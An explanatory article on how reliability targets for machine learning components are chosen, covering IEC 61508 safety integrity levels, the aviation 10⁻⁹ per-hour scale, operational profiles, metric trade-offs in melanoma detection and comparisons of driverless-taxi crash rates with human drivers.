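# Reliability targets for machine learning systems: how they are selected and who sets them

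## What a reliability target is and where the familiar numbers come from

A reliability target is the highest failure rate or failure probability that a system or component may have in a stated use. For example, the emergency shutdown valve on a chemical reactor may have to work at least 99 out of every 100 times the pressure climbs too high. Engineers have set such targets since the 1960s, and for much conventional safety equipment they can start from a published scale. They now also build trained models into cars, aircraft, medical devices and industrial machines. A machine learning component consists of such a model, the hardware it runs on, and the processing before and after it. No standard figure exists for these components, so somebody has to choose one. The best-known older scales come from an international standard for industrial safety systems and from the certification of Concorde,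 and both rest on assumptions that are easy to forget when people quote the numbers without them.

### Failures and hazards

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines a failure as any occurrence after which a part no longer functions as intended. This includes both loss of function and malfunction, so a smoke detector has failed if it stays silent in a fire or sounds in clean air. The FAA distinguishes failures from errors, such as a mistake by a designer or mechanic, which can cause failures. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) use "fault" for the presumed cause of a failure. They warn that "error" has a separate meaning in machine learning theory, where it is roughly the distance between the function a model has learned and the one it should have learned.

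Safety targets concern dangerous failures, the ones that can contribute to harm. If a shutdown valve closes when nothing is wrong, the plant loses a day's production, but if the valve sticks open, people can die. A device can therefore easily meet its safety target and still fail often enough to frustrate its operator.

A hazard is a situation that can lead to harm. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) treats "hazard" as a synonym for "failure condition", the term aviation engineers use. Which failures are dangerous depends on the hazards of the particular use, so engineers set the reliability figure fairly late. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) describes a sequence in which engineers list the hazards, judge how likely and serious each one is, choose safeguards, and then write the performance and reliability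 requirements.

### What has to accompany the number

A reliability target needs a unit as well as a number. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) collects limits from several industries. Under a British limit for nuclear reactors, a failure that could kill more than 100 people should have a probability below 10⁻⁷ (one in ten million) per year. British aviation authorities once used the same number for severe accidents caused by an aircraft's systems, but per flight hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so the two limits differ by almost four orders of magnitude.

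For functions that act rarely, engineers usually state the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a function fails when it is called on. For functions that act continuously or often, they state a failure rate per hour. Road safety figures are often given per mile, and converting them to hourly rates requires an assumption about speed. One crash per million miles is one per 50,000 hours at 20 miles an hour and about one per 14,000 hours at 70.

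The choice of unit can make a design look safer. An undated page on MathPages compares two aircraft systems, one with a risk that grows with time in the air and one with a fixed risk per flight, such as a take-off system. On ten-hour flights, both have a risk of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. On two-hour flights, the time-dependent system stays at 10⁻⁹, but the take-off system rises to 5 × 10⁻⁹ because the same risk per flight is spread over a fifth as many hours. Under an FAA rule, if a failure matters only in one phase of flight, the manufacturer should meet the limit per flight rather than average the risk over a long cruise. The take-off system's risk is 10⁻⁸ per flight, which is ten times a limit of 10⁻⁹, whether the flight lasts two hours or ten.

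A target also needs an operational design domain, meaning the conditions under which the system is designed to work. A failure rate is an average over the situations the system encounters, so it changes when those situations change. The National Academies give the example of an automated driving system built only for freeways, in daytime and good weather. A failure rate measured there gives no information about a country road in fog, and any safety guarantee lapses once the car leaves the domain. If the car relies on a trained vision model to check for fog, it may also be wrong about whether it has left the domain.

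Finally, a target needs a confidence level, because engineers cannot observe a failure rate directly and have to estimate it from tests or service records. Goldman and Tsotsos point out that standard statistical practice is to report any such estimate with an interval, as in an accuracy of 93.5 ± 0.2%, and that deep learning papers do not routinely do this. Safety engineers mostly care about one side of the interval. They want to know how sure they can be that the true failure rate is below the limit. Without a required confidence level, a developer could run a hundred trials, see no failures, and report a failure rate of zero, even though a component that fails once in every hundred trials on average would pass that test 37% of the time.

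Two numbers apply to the whole system, and people often confuse them. The acceptance criterion is the level of risk at which the system counts as safe enough to use. EU rules for automated driving, for instance, contain an indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. The validation target is the test result that a developer must reach to show that the system meets the criterion. If a regulator accepts one injury crash per million miles, a sensible validation target might be three million miles without an injury crash, because a car whose crash rate is exactly at the limit has only about a 5% chance of getting that far. The three million miles follow from the criterion and the confidence wanted. Whether one injury crash per million miles is tolerable is a separate judgement about risk.

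A single component needs its own target, usually derived from the system's. Pai's example is an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a no-entry sign. The limit for losing the warning is 10⁻³ per flight hour, and the machine learning component that looks for the signs has a target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Quoting either figure as "the reliability of the warning system" would mislead, because the two figures apply to different things and have different units.

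### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety functions that depend on electrical, electronic or programmable equipment. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets international standards in electrical engineering, published it in 1997, according to Ladkin (2008). Committees for particular industries write their own standards within its framework. Ladkin also reports that the British Health and Safety Executive uses it in judging whether a company has reduced a risk "as low as reasonably practicable", as English law requires.

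The standard sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a set of required development methods and two ranges of failure rates. Each level needs two ranges because some safety functions go unused for years while others operate all the time, as the testing company Intertek (2026) explains. The sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs puts the boundary between the two types at one demand per year. The ranges in the table are from the 2010 edition, as reproduced by Intertek, and the last column restates the upper limits in words.

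| Level | Probability of dangerous failure on demand (rarely used functions) | Dangerous failures per hour (often or continuously used functions) | Upper limit in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 10,000 demands, or 1 in 100 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 1,000 demands, or 1 in 10 million hours |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 100 demands, or 1 in 1 million hours |
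| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 10 demands, or 1 in 100,000 hours |

The per-demand and per-hour ranges differ by a factor of 10,000, about the number of hours in a year. If a function fails at a given hourly rate and is not tested or repaired, the probability that it has failed after a year is therefore roughly the value in the neighbouring column.

The scale stops at 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour because of limits on what engineers can achieve, not because of how much risk society accepts. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the next edition, explains that these limits represent what relatively complex systems, such as programmable electronics, can currently achieve. Simpler designs may do better. The British regulator HSE likewise gives 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour as the lowest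 rate that anyone can claim for a high-integrity system in continuous use.

The IEC also leaves open which level a given function needs, so a plant operator cannot look up the required SIL for a particular valve in IEC 61508. The committee states in the draft that the choice requires detailed knowledge of the application, and it gives example methods but requires none of them. The 2010 edition is still the published one. Voting on its successor, which IEC (2026) lists under the same title, closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

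### From a rate per hour to a probability on demand

An hourly failure rate and a probability of failure on demand can describe the same hardware. Converting one into the other requires knowing how long a failure can stay hidden.

Take the shutdown valve again. Suppose pressure in the reactor gets out of hand once in ten years, and the operator will tolerate an actual accident once in 2,000 years. For rarely used functions the required probability of failure on demand is the tolerable accident rate divided by the demand rate, a formula that appears in Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, a support page from the automation company:

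(1/2,000 per year) ÷ (1/10 per year) = 0.005

The valve may fail on at most one demand in 200, which puts the function in SIL 2.

Suppose now that the valve fails dangerously at a constant rate of λ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, about once in 57 years, and that nobody notices until the next test. The chance that it has already failed t hours after a test is about λt, so long as that product is small. A demand can come at any moment between tests, so the figure that counts is the average of λt over the test interval T, which is λT/2. With a test every year:

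2 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.0088

That is within the SIL 2 range but misses the target of 0.005. Testing the valve every six months halves the figure to 0.0044, which meets the target without any change to the valve itself. If the same valve operated in continuous mode, its 2 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour would place it in SIL 1.

The FAA applies similar arithmetic to hidden failures in aircraft that could become serious when combined with other failures. One acceptable way to limit them is to keep the product of failure rate and exposure time at or below 1/1,000. With a failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, that means checking for the failure at least every 500 hours.

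### The aviation scale

Aviation regulators start from the consequence of a failure and set an upper limit on its average probability, which they call a quantitative safety objective. The FAA's current scale for large aircraft, harmonised with the European one, is as follows.

| Severity | Typical effect | Term in the regulation | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | Probable | 10⁻³ |
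| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ |

The binding regulation sets the requirements for the upper three grades in words. For example, a catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable". The numbers appear in an advisory circular that lacks the force of law, and the FAA will consider other ways of showing compliance. Manufacturers need not calculate anything for minor conditions. For the two strictest grades, a result within a factor of three of the limit can still pass, because data on component failures are rarely precise enough to justify a stricter comparison.

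The figure of 10⁻⁹ goes back to Concorde. According to the FAA, the British Civil Aviation Authority in the 1960s put the probability of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours. It roughly estimated that a tenth of those accidents came from the design of the aircraft's systems, and concluded that a new aircraft should have fewer than one such accident per ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Adding up every hazard to check that total proved onerous, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred failure conditions that could destroy it and assigned each an equal share, which gave 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982.

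The inputs were all imprecise. The accident rate was an order-of-magnitude figure, the tenth was a rough estimate, and the hundred was a working assumption that made certification manageable. The FAA now defends the values on other grounds, saying it has kept them because the safety achieved in service with them, alongside fail-safe design and engineering judgement, is still acceptable. That is a good argument for aircraft, but it does not by itself justify using the values elsewhere. Anyone who applies 10⁻⁹ to a car or a robot also adopts the assumption of a hundred failure conditions and the accident record of early jet aviation. The International Federation of Airworthiness still uses the division by a hundred to explain the 10⁻⁹ per hour that European regulators planned to apply to electric air taxis over cities.

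The FAA qualifies the 10⁻⁹ figure in three ways that people tend to omit when they quote it. No single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability. A calculation that meets 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience shows that the failure does happen. The probability values are also not goals for accident rates.

### Random failures and systematic faults

The probability calculations behind both scales were developed for random hardware failures, such as a relay corroding, a capacitor drying out or a valve seat cracking. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will fail, but a large population of relays that are past their early defects and not yet worn out will fail at a fairly steady rate. Manufacturers can measure that rate and combine it with the rates for other parts. They can also improve reliability by adding duplicates, since two relays that fail independently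 will seldom fail together.

Systematic faults come from mistakes in the requirements, design or implementation. A program that mishandles a certain combination of sensor readings will do so every time that combination occurs, from the first day of service. The program does not wear out, and a second computer running it fails at the same moment as the first. The failure rate depends on how often that combination occurs in use. The developer may not know how often that is, because they would have corrected the program if they had known about the combination.

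The IEC committee accepts in its draft that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", but it allows a developer who has met all the standard's requirements to claim the numerical target of a SIL for a complete safety function, including its software. The claim rests on calculated failure rates for the hardware and on the methods used for the software. Higher levels require stricter methods, and Omron lists the annexes in which the standard grades its hardware and software requirements by level. The committee says these requirements come from experience and judgement in industrial practice. A SIL 3 label on a function that contains software is therefore partly a convention, though one supported by decades of practice.

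Pai notes that in conventional aviation systems, engineers have allocated quantitative safety objectives only to hardware, and that the guidelines for airborne software deliberately avoid failure probabilities. The FAA observes that exhaustive testing of complex, integrated systems is either impossible, because nobody can determine all their states, or impractical, because there would be too many tests. Developers instead use development assurance, a planned set of activities meant to find and correct mistakes in requirements, design and implementation. The required rigor depends on the development assurance level, which runs from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for functions whose failure would not affect safety.

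Severity determines both the objective and the level, so the two are easy to confuse. A catastrophic failure condition has a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, and software that could cause it is assigned level A. But level A describes how people developed the software. It doesn't mean that the software fails less than once in a billion hours, and nobody has to run a test to show that. Pai expects aviation regulators to ask for both a level and a numerical objective for machine learning components, whose mistakes are systematic, like those of other software, but frequent enough to count.

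## Why no standard value exists for machine learning components

Aviation engineers give hardware a numerical limit and software a development level, but neither approach suits machine learning components well. Engineers and lawyers give roughly five reasons why nobody has published a standard failure rate for these components. Some of the reasons apply equally to conventional parts such as valves. Two are particular to trained models, which lack a written specification and fail at different rates depending on where they are used.

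### Trained models as software

A trained model runs as software, and software standards committees have been wary of failure rates. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reports that the committee behind DO-178C, the main guideline for airborne software, declined even to give guidance on predicting reliability from the structure of the code or from how quickly testers find defects, because it had no confidence in the results.

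Daniels and Tudor share that view and support it with examples. Suppose a program adds one to a counter each time it runs, and the counter overflows at 65,536. The program works 65,535 times in a row and fails on the next run. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure, then crashes on 29 February 2020.

Ladkin (2022) replies in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* that both examples break the rules of the method. To estimate a failure probability, testers must define what counts as one trial, start every trial from the same state, and ensure that earlier trials cannot affect later ones. Resetting the counter before each run satisfies those rules. The leap-year test never included a leap day, so it supports no conclusion about leap days.

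The main protection software of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England had a limit of 10⁻³ failures per demand. This limit was fairly mild because other systems, including a hard-wired one, backed up the software. *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2022) reports that engineers eventually used statistical testing to demonstrate with high confidence that the software met the limit. Littlewood and Strigini accept that nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹ failures per hour this way before a system enters service, but they worry that a general rejection of statistics would leave developers arguing that a system is safe because they followed best practice.

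Software can therefore have a failure probability, at least where the task is well defined and the limit is modest. A trained model is in one respect an easier case than the programs above, because, as Pai points out, a simple feedforward network keeps no memory between inputs and so has no counter to overflow. Independent failures are harder to get, because successive frames from a video camera look much alike, and a model that misses a sign in one frame will probably miss it in the next.

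The more serious difficulty is specifying what the model must do. With conventional software, developers write down what the program must do, and reviewers check the code and tests against that document. Burton (2022) explains in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that, for a trained model, the training data take the place of a detailed specification. Listing the correct output for every possible input is feasible only for trivial applications. Even for a task like "detect a pedestrian in the road", somebody has to decide what counts as a pedestrian, how far away and how well hidden the person may be, and how many frames in a row the model may get wrong before the car does something dangerous.

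Conventional software can do without a failure rate because its development methods give people other reasons to trust it. Ladkin (2024) observes in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle software whose internal workings nobody can analyse. People therefore have fewer of these reasons to trust a trained model, so a measured failure rate matters more for it.

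*Machine learning failure modes and failure rates* (Pai, 2023), a post to a safety engineering mailing list, describes a disagreement within the joint committee that was writing guidance on machine learning in aircraft over whether a trained model has a failure rate at all. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency had accepted failure rates for trained models in a draft while rejecting them for software, which Pai considered a contradiction. A practical defence of the agency's position is that developers of a conventional program try to remove every mistake they know of, whereas developers of a model release it knowing that it will be wrong on some share of its inputs.

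### One model, two failure rates

Once training has stopped, a model of the kind Pai analyses gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. It is either right or wrong about a particular image, and chance enters only through which images turn up. Pai therefore defines the failure probability as a sum over all possible inputs x:

P(failure) = Σ e(x) · p(x)

Here e(x) is 1 if the model's output for x is wrong and 0 if it is right, and p(x) is the probability that x occurs in use. The developer determines e(x) by training the model. The values of p(x), called the operational profile, depend on where and how people use the model.

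A textbook chapter from Carnegie Mellon University, *Planning for Mistakes*, mentions a train's obstacle detector that works in almost all cases but has difficulty recognising wheelchair users. To put invented numbers on it, suppose the detector watches level crossings and misses 1 in 10,000 people on foot and 1 in 5 wheelchair users. At a rural crossing, one person in 1,000 uses a wheelchair. At a crossing beside a rehabilitation hospital, one in 20 does. The probability of missing a person is then:

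- Rural crossing: 0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.2 ≈ 0.0003, or about 1 in 3,300
- Hospital crossing: 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.2 ≈ 0.0101, or about 1 in 99

The same model has a miss rate at the hospital crossing more than 30 times its rate at the rural one. On the IEC 61508 scale for rarely used functions, the rural figure falls in the range for SIL 3 and the hospital figure in the range for SIL 1. A developer who filled half the test set with wheelchair users, to examine the hard cases properly, would measure a miss rate of about 10%, which is wrong for both crossings. A wheelchair user's risk of being missed is one in five at either crossing, but this is barely visible in the rural average.

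Publishing a separate error rate for each group of people would let the railway weight the rates by each group's local share. But this works only for groups that someone has identified and measured. Burton argues that nobody can fully describe the distribution of inputs for a task as complex as automated driving, so any failure rate measured for it is an approximation.

The reliability of products without machine learning also depends on where they are used. Ladkin's 2022 article gives the analogy of a company that sells fair coins and tests them indoors, in summer, during office hours. A customer plans to toss them on winter evenings in a windy beer garden. The hour makes no difference, but the wind might, so the company can honestly offer a result only for the conditions it tested. Daniels and Tudor give an example from conventional software, the Ariane 5 rocket, where a change in operational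 profile from Ariane 4 had catastrophic effects on the software's behaviour.

Engineers know less about which conditions matter for a machine learning component than for a coin or a relay. They can use physics to list the few conditions that affect a coin toss, and they can do much the same for a relay with temperature, vibration and voltage. An image model's output may depend on a type of coat, a camera lens or the angle of the sun, and its developers may find this out only after an error.

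The profile also changes over time. Pai treats the failure probability as constant only while the distribution of inputs stays stable. For this reason, the National Academies recommend continued checks after deployment, with monitoring built into the system and periodic re-evaluation by auditors. A relay maker also has to allow for ageing, but a model can become less reliable even if the model itself does not change.

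### What happens after an error

Burton counts a model's error as a safety-related failure only when later processing fails to compensate for it well enough to prevent an unsafe action. That processing might include a plausibility check, a second calculation, or a rule that discards outputs when the input looks unlike the training data.

People can also catch errors. In Pai's example of a warning system for taxiing aircraft, engineers rate the loss of a warning as minor because the pilots are already looking for no-entry signs, and the system is there in case they are distracted. If the same detector applied the brakes on its own, the engineers would have to assess the consequences again. The National Academies draw a similar contrast between models that advise a doctor, who stays responsible for the patient, and safety functions, which generally have to be shown to work without human intervention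 before deployment.

It is uncertain how much protection these layers give. If a model misses 5% of tumours and a doctor finds four-fifths of those, the overall miss rate is 1%. This assumes that the doctor examines every scan as carefully as before the model was introduced, and experience with cars gives some reason to doubt that. Ladkin (2024) notes at least two fatal accidents in which Tesla's Autopilot failed to recognise an obstacle and the driver, who was supposed to be supervising, did not react.

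Duplication also has limits. Daniels and Tudor describe a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which participants independently wrote programs to the same requirements. The programs failed together much more often than the experimenters expected. Hatton later used the same data to estimate that a majority vote among three versions was five to nine times as reliable as a single version, which is much less than the gain would be if the versions failed independently.

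For these reasons, no single *requirement* can suit every machine learning component, but the same is true of valves. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) finds a link between reliability and consequences in every safety-critical field it covers. However, a valve maker can publish a failure rate that holds in many plants under stated conditions, and each operator can compare it with the rate their plant requires. A model's developer usually has no failure rate that holds across many settings, as the level-crossing example shows.

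### Choosing what to measure

Before anyone can set a limit on errors, they have to decide how to count them. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) divides this into four choices: which metric to use, how to balance several metrics, how to measure them, and where to set the acceptance threshold. The paper is about the EU AI Act, which requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", and its running example is software that checks moles for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

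Because melanoma is rare, a program that always answers "no melanoma" could score about as well as an app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 people each have one mole checked and 200 of the moles are melanomas. The program is right 99,800 times, an accuracy of 99.8%. Its specificity, the share of harmless moles that it clears, is 100%, but its sensitivity, the share of melanomas that it finds, is zero.

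The news headline that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite for the app refers to "ruling out cancer", which most naturally means that 99.8% of the app's all-clears are correct. The useless program also matches that figure, because 99,800 of its 100,000 all-clears are correct. The app may be very good, but nobody can tell from the percentage alone.

Unlike the useless program, a real model gives each mole a score and raises an alarm when the score is above a cut-off. The developer can set the cut-off low to catch more melanomas, or high to avoid false alarms. The results below are also invented.

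| | Always "no" | Low cut-off | High cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found, of 200 | 0 | 180 | 120 |
| False alarms, among 99,800 harmless moles | 0 | 4,990 | 499 |
| Sensitivity (also called recall) | 0% | 90% | 60% |
| Specificity | 100% | 95% | 99.5% |
| Accuracy | 99.8% | 95.0% | 99.4% |
| Precision (share of alarms that are correct) | undefined | 3.5% | 19.4% |
| Balanced accuracy (mean of sensitivity and specificity) | 50% | 92.5% | 79.8% |
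| F1 score (harmonic mean of precision and recall) | 0 | 0.07 | 0.29 |

The useless program has the highest accuracy. The low cut-off has the better balanced accuracy and the high one has the better F1 score, although both are respectable measures that combine two others into one number. Both settings use the same model, so they would have the same AUROC, a third popular measure, which summarises how well the scores separate melanomas from harmless moles across all cut-offs.

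Choosing between the cut-offs therefore means deciding how much worse a missed melanoma is than a false alarm. If a miss is U times as bad, the total harm is 20U + 4,990 at the low cut-off and 80U + 499 at the high one, so the low cut-off is better when U is above about 75. A developer who reports only the F1 score takes a position on U without stating it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that some people would reject the calculation altogether, because it assumes that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service. Reporting each metric separately makes the trade-off easier to see, but the developer then needs a threshold for each.

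Reliability is also hard to measure. The test set should resemble the patients who will use the system, because melanoma can look different in different populations. Developers commonly keep the share of each group the same in the training and test data. But two sexes, five age bands, six skin types and two diagnoses give 120 combinations, and some will contain very few patients. If the test set has 20 melanomas from one group and the model finds 18, the estimated sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%.

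Developers also have to decide whether to split the data by image or by patient. Splitting by patient gives a better idea of how the model will do on new people, but makes it harder to balance the images. To estimate uncertainty, many developers use bootstrapping, which means redrawing many test sets from the same data to see how much the score varies. Bootstrapping cannot make up for patients missing from the data.

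The developer must still choose the threshold. The obvious benchmark is a human doing the same job, but that could be the average dermatologist or the best one. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that the right threshold depends on the system's role. If the software replaces dermatologists' yearly check-ups of high-risk patients, it should do better than the dermatologists. If it only supports family doctors who see the general population, a lower threshold may be enough. The developer must also decide whether every subgroup has to pass, and whether the estimate alone or its whole interval has to clear the threshold.

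Conventional safety engineers avoid much of this by counting only dangerous failures. That measure alone would not work for melanoma detection, because software that flagged every mole would score perfectly. A plant's owner pays for a shutdown valve's false alarms and can replace the valve, but false alarms from a medical test put patients through unnecessary examinations and worry. A useful standard for such a test would need at least two numbers, one for missed cases and one for false alarms.

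### Uses without a track record

The British authority started from an accident rate for airliners when it set the 10⁻⁹ target for aircraft. Many uses of machine learning have no comparable baseline. Developers can compare software that takes over an existing procedure with the people who did the job before, but for a new procedure they have to work out the possible harms and judge directly whether those are acceptable. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report a general lack of scientific consensus on acceptable error rates across the fields that the AI Act covers.

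Incidents are also poorly recorded. Ladkin's 2024 article cites US accident investigators, who found that Uber's 40 experimental cars had been in 37 incidents, many of them collisions, in the 18 months to March 2018. Without the distance driven, nobody can turn that count into a rate. The National Academies want companies to report crashes and near misses regularly to an independent body, as civil aviation does.

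Better reporting would weaken this reason over time, though probably more slowly than it did for aircraft. According to Daniels and Tudor, a reliability claim based on past operation holds only for the software version that people ran, on the same hardware and with the same operational profile. Companies may replace a model several times a year, and each new version would then need its own record or an argument that the old record still applies. Even a long record gives only the observed failure rate, and somebody still has to decide whether to accept it.

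### The case for standard values

The case for a standard value is strongest for narrow tasks that a system repeats many times. Sizewell B is a precedent for software in general. Aviation committees also publish minimum performance standards for particular functions, which Pai takes as a model for machine learning, although the existing standards do not cover it. For cars, the National Academies point to UN Regulation 157, which requires cars with automated lane keeping to pass a fixed set of scenarios before approval. They compare it to a driving test. Passing shows that a car can handle those scenarios, but not how often it will fail on the road. The National Academies suggest that experts keep changing test scenarios so that manufacturers cannot build cars just to pass them.

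Pai's airport sign detector looks like a good candidate for a standard failure rate. It looks for one type of sign from an aircraft taxiing at no more than 30 knots, at distances of up to 85 metres, and the pilots are looking too. To publish a figure that meant the same thing for every manufacturer, a committee would have to fix:

- what counts as one trial and what counts as a miss, for example one approach to a sign without a warning in time
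- the operational profile, including the mix of airports, light and weather, and perhaps how often snow covers the signs
- what the rest of the system does with the output, and what the pilots do
- the metric, any separate limit on false alarms, and the confidence level

The committee would not need to prescribe a particular model, but each manufacturer's evidence would apply only to one version of its model on one set of hardware. The manufacturer would also need a reliable way to detect and record failures in service.

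Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that uniform thresholds "cannot work", given the variety of high-risk uses under the AI Act. This is a convincing objection to one figure for all of them, but it does not rule out a figure for airport signs. They also doubt that more specialised standards would settle the value judgements, partly because European standards bodies tend to avoid such questions, though a committee could choose to address them. A committee setting a standard for melanoma software would need at least two sets of figures, one for replacing a dermatologist's check-up and one for supporting a family doctor. For each use, it would have to state how many false alarms it would accept to find one more melanoma.

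## Choosing how much risk the whole system may carry

Somebody has to set the acceptance criterion, the amount of harm that the complete system may do, before a committee can decide how many melanomas a program may miss or how many no-entry signs a detector may overlook. Engineers and regulators have several rules for choosing it. They can compare the new system with the people or machines that do the job today, cap each person's risk of death, add safety measures until the cost becomes unreasonable, weigh one kind of error against another, or ask the public. For a car, these rules can give limits that differ by more than a factor of ten, so a developer who is free to pick the rule has considerable control over the limit.

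### Comparison with people

A popular rule is that a system may do no more harm than a human doing the same job. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) propose comparing machine learning systems with human performance or with systems that don't use machine learning. They call this the most practical option for now, and doubt that anyone can give fixed answers while the technology is changing so fast.

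The rule also needs to specify which human drivers count. The average driver's crash rate includes crashes by people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) distinguish how people actually drive from how well a person could drive, and consider both fair comparisons. The choice between them can decide whether a car passes. Suppose that drivers in a city have 2 injury crashes per million miles, and that impaired or distracted drivers cause 40% of those crashes while covering 10% of the miles. The remaining drivers then have 2 × 0.6 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.3 crashes per million miles. An automated car with a rate of 1.6 would be safer than the average driver but not as safe as an attentive, unimpaired one.

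The 10% is the weak point in that calculation, because police record whether a driver in a crash was drunk, but nobody records how many miles people drive drunk. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, gives this as a reason for using all drivers as the baseline in its published crash statistics. When it examines how well its software avoids collisions, it uses the stricter baseline of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard. British law also refers to a careful and competent driver.

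The best driver is harder still to identify. An average driver who covers 650,000 miles in a lifetime, at 2 injury crashes per million miles, can expect 1.3 such crashes. About a quarter of these drivers will have none, so a clean record is weak evidence of exceptional skill. The problem is smaller for doctors, because researchers can give a hundred dermatologists the same thousand photographs and rank the dermatologists by their answers.

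The comparison also depends on how the system works with its human counterpart. Suppose a dermatologist finds 85% of melanomas and the software's misses are independent of the dermatologist's.

| Arrangement | Share of melanomas found | Software sensitivity needed to match the dermatologist alone |
|---|---|---|
| Software replaces the dermatologist | s | 85% |
| Software sorts cases, and the dermatologist sees only those it flags | 0.85 × s | 100% |
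| Dermatologist sees everyone, and software gives a second opinion that can only add cases | 1 − 0.15 × (1 − s) | any |

Software that finds 95% of melanomas would do better than the dermatologist if it replaced them. If it sorted the cases before the dermatologist saw them, the two together would find only 81%. As a second opinion, even software that finds 60% would raise the total to 94%. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that a supporting role may justify a lower threshold, which therefore suits second opinions much better than sorting. In practice, the software and the dermatologist tend to miss the same melanomas, since some moles are hard for everybody. Sorting is therefore less harmful, and a second opinion less useful, than the table implies. A clinic might also accept a small loss from sorting if sorting let the dermatologist see patients who now wait months.

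### Crash rates as a human baseline

Driverless taxis offer the best-documented comparison between a machine learning system and people. American operators must report their crashes to the national road safety regulator, and Waymo also publishes its mileage, which its competitors mostly do not. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), published in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, compares crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 with those of human drivers. The human rates come from police-reported crashes and state mileage data for the same types of vehicle and road in the same places. Waymo's cars had significantly lower rates of injury crashes, serious injury crashes and crashes that set off an airbag. They did not have a significantly higher rate than human drivers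 for any of the 11 crash types.

Many of these researchers work for Waymo. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, a later company study by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, also matched the time of day and the day of the week. Teoh and colleagues worked independently of the company. Because operators must report scrapes that ordinary drivers would ignore, they read the operators' descriptions of 977 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They counted 64 crashes that met this test for Waymo in about 50 million driverless miles.

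| Study | Driverless miles | Outcome | Difference from human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | 96% lower (87–99%) |
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Airbag crashes between vehicles at intersections | 91% lower (76–98%) |
| Scanlon and colleagues | 127 million | Any injury | 82% lower (77–88%) |
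| Scanlon and colleagues | 127 million | Serious or fatal injury | 90% lower (78–100%) |
| Teoh and colleagues | about 50 million | Crashes a reasonable person would report | 68% lower (60–75%) |

These differences are large, and they are in the same direction in the independent study and the company's. Their exact size depends on how the human baseline is calculated. People do not report every injury crash to the police, so Waymo assumes that 32% of these crashes are missing from the human data and raises the human rate to compensate. Waymo reports that over 271.3 million miles up to June 2026, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against an adjusted human rate of 3.77, a reduction of 82%. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%.

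Location matters more. The human rate in the same data is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a car with a rate of 3 would have less than half the local drivers' rate in San Francisco but about 1.5 times their rate in Phoenix. Road type can also make a car look safer than it is. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* examines a claim that one group of partially automated cars crashed 43% less often than a less automated group. Adjusting for the share of driving on freeways reduced the difference to 10%.

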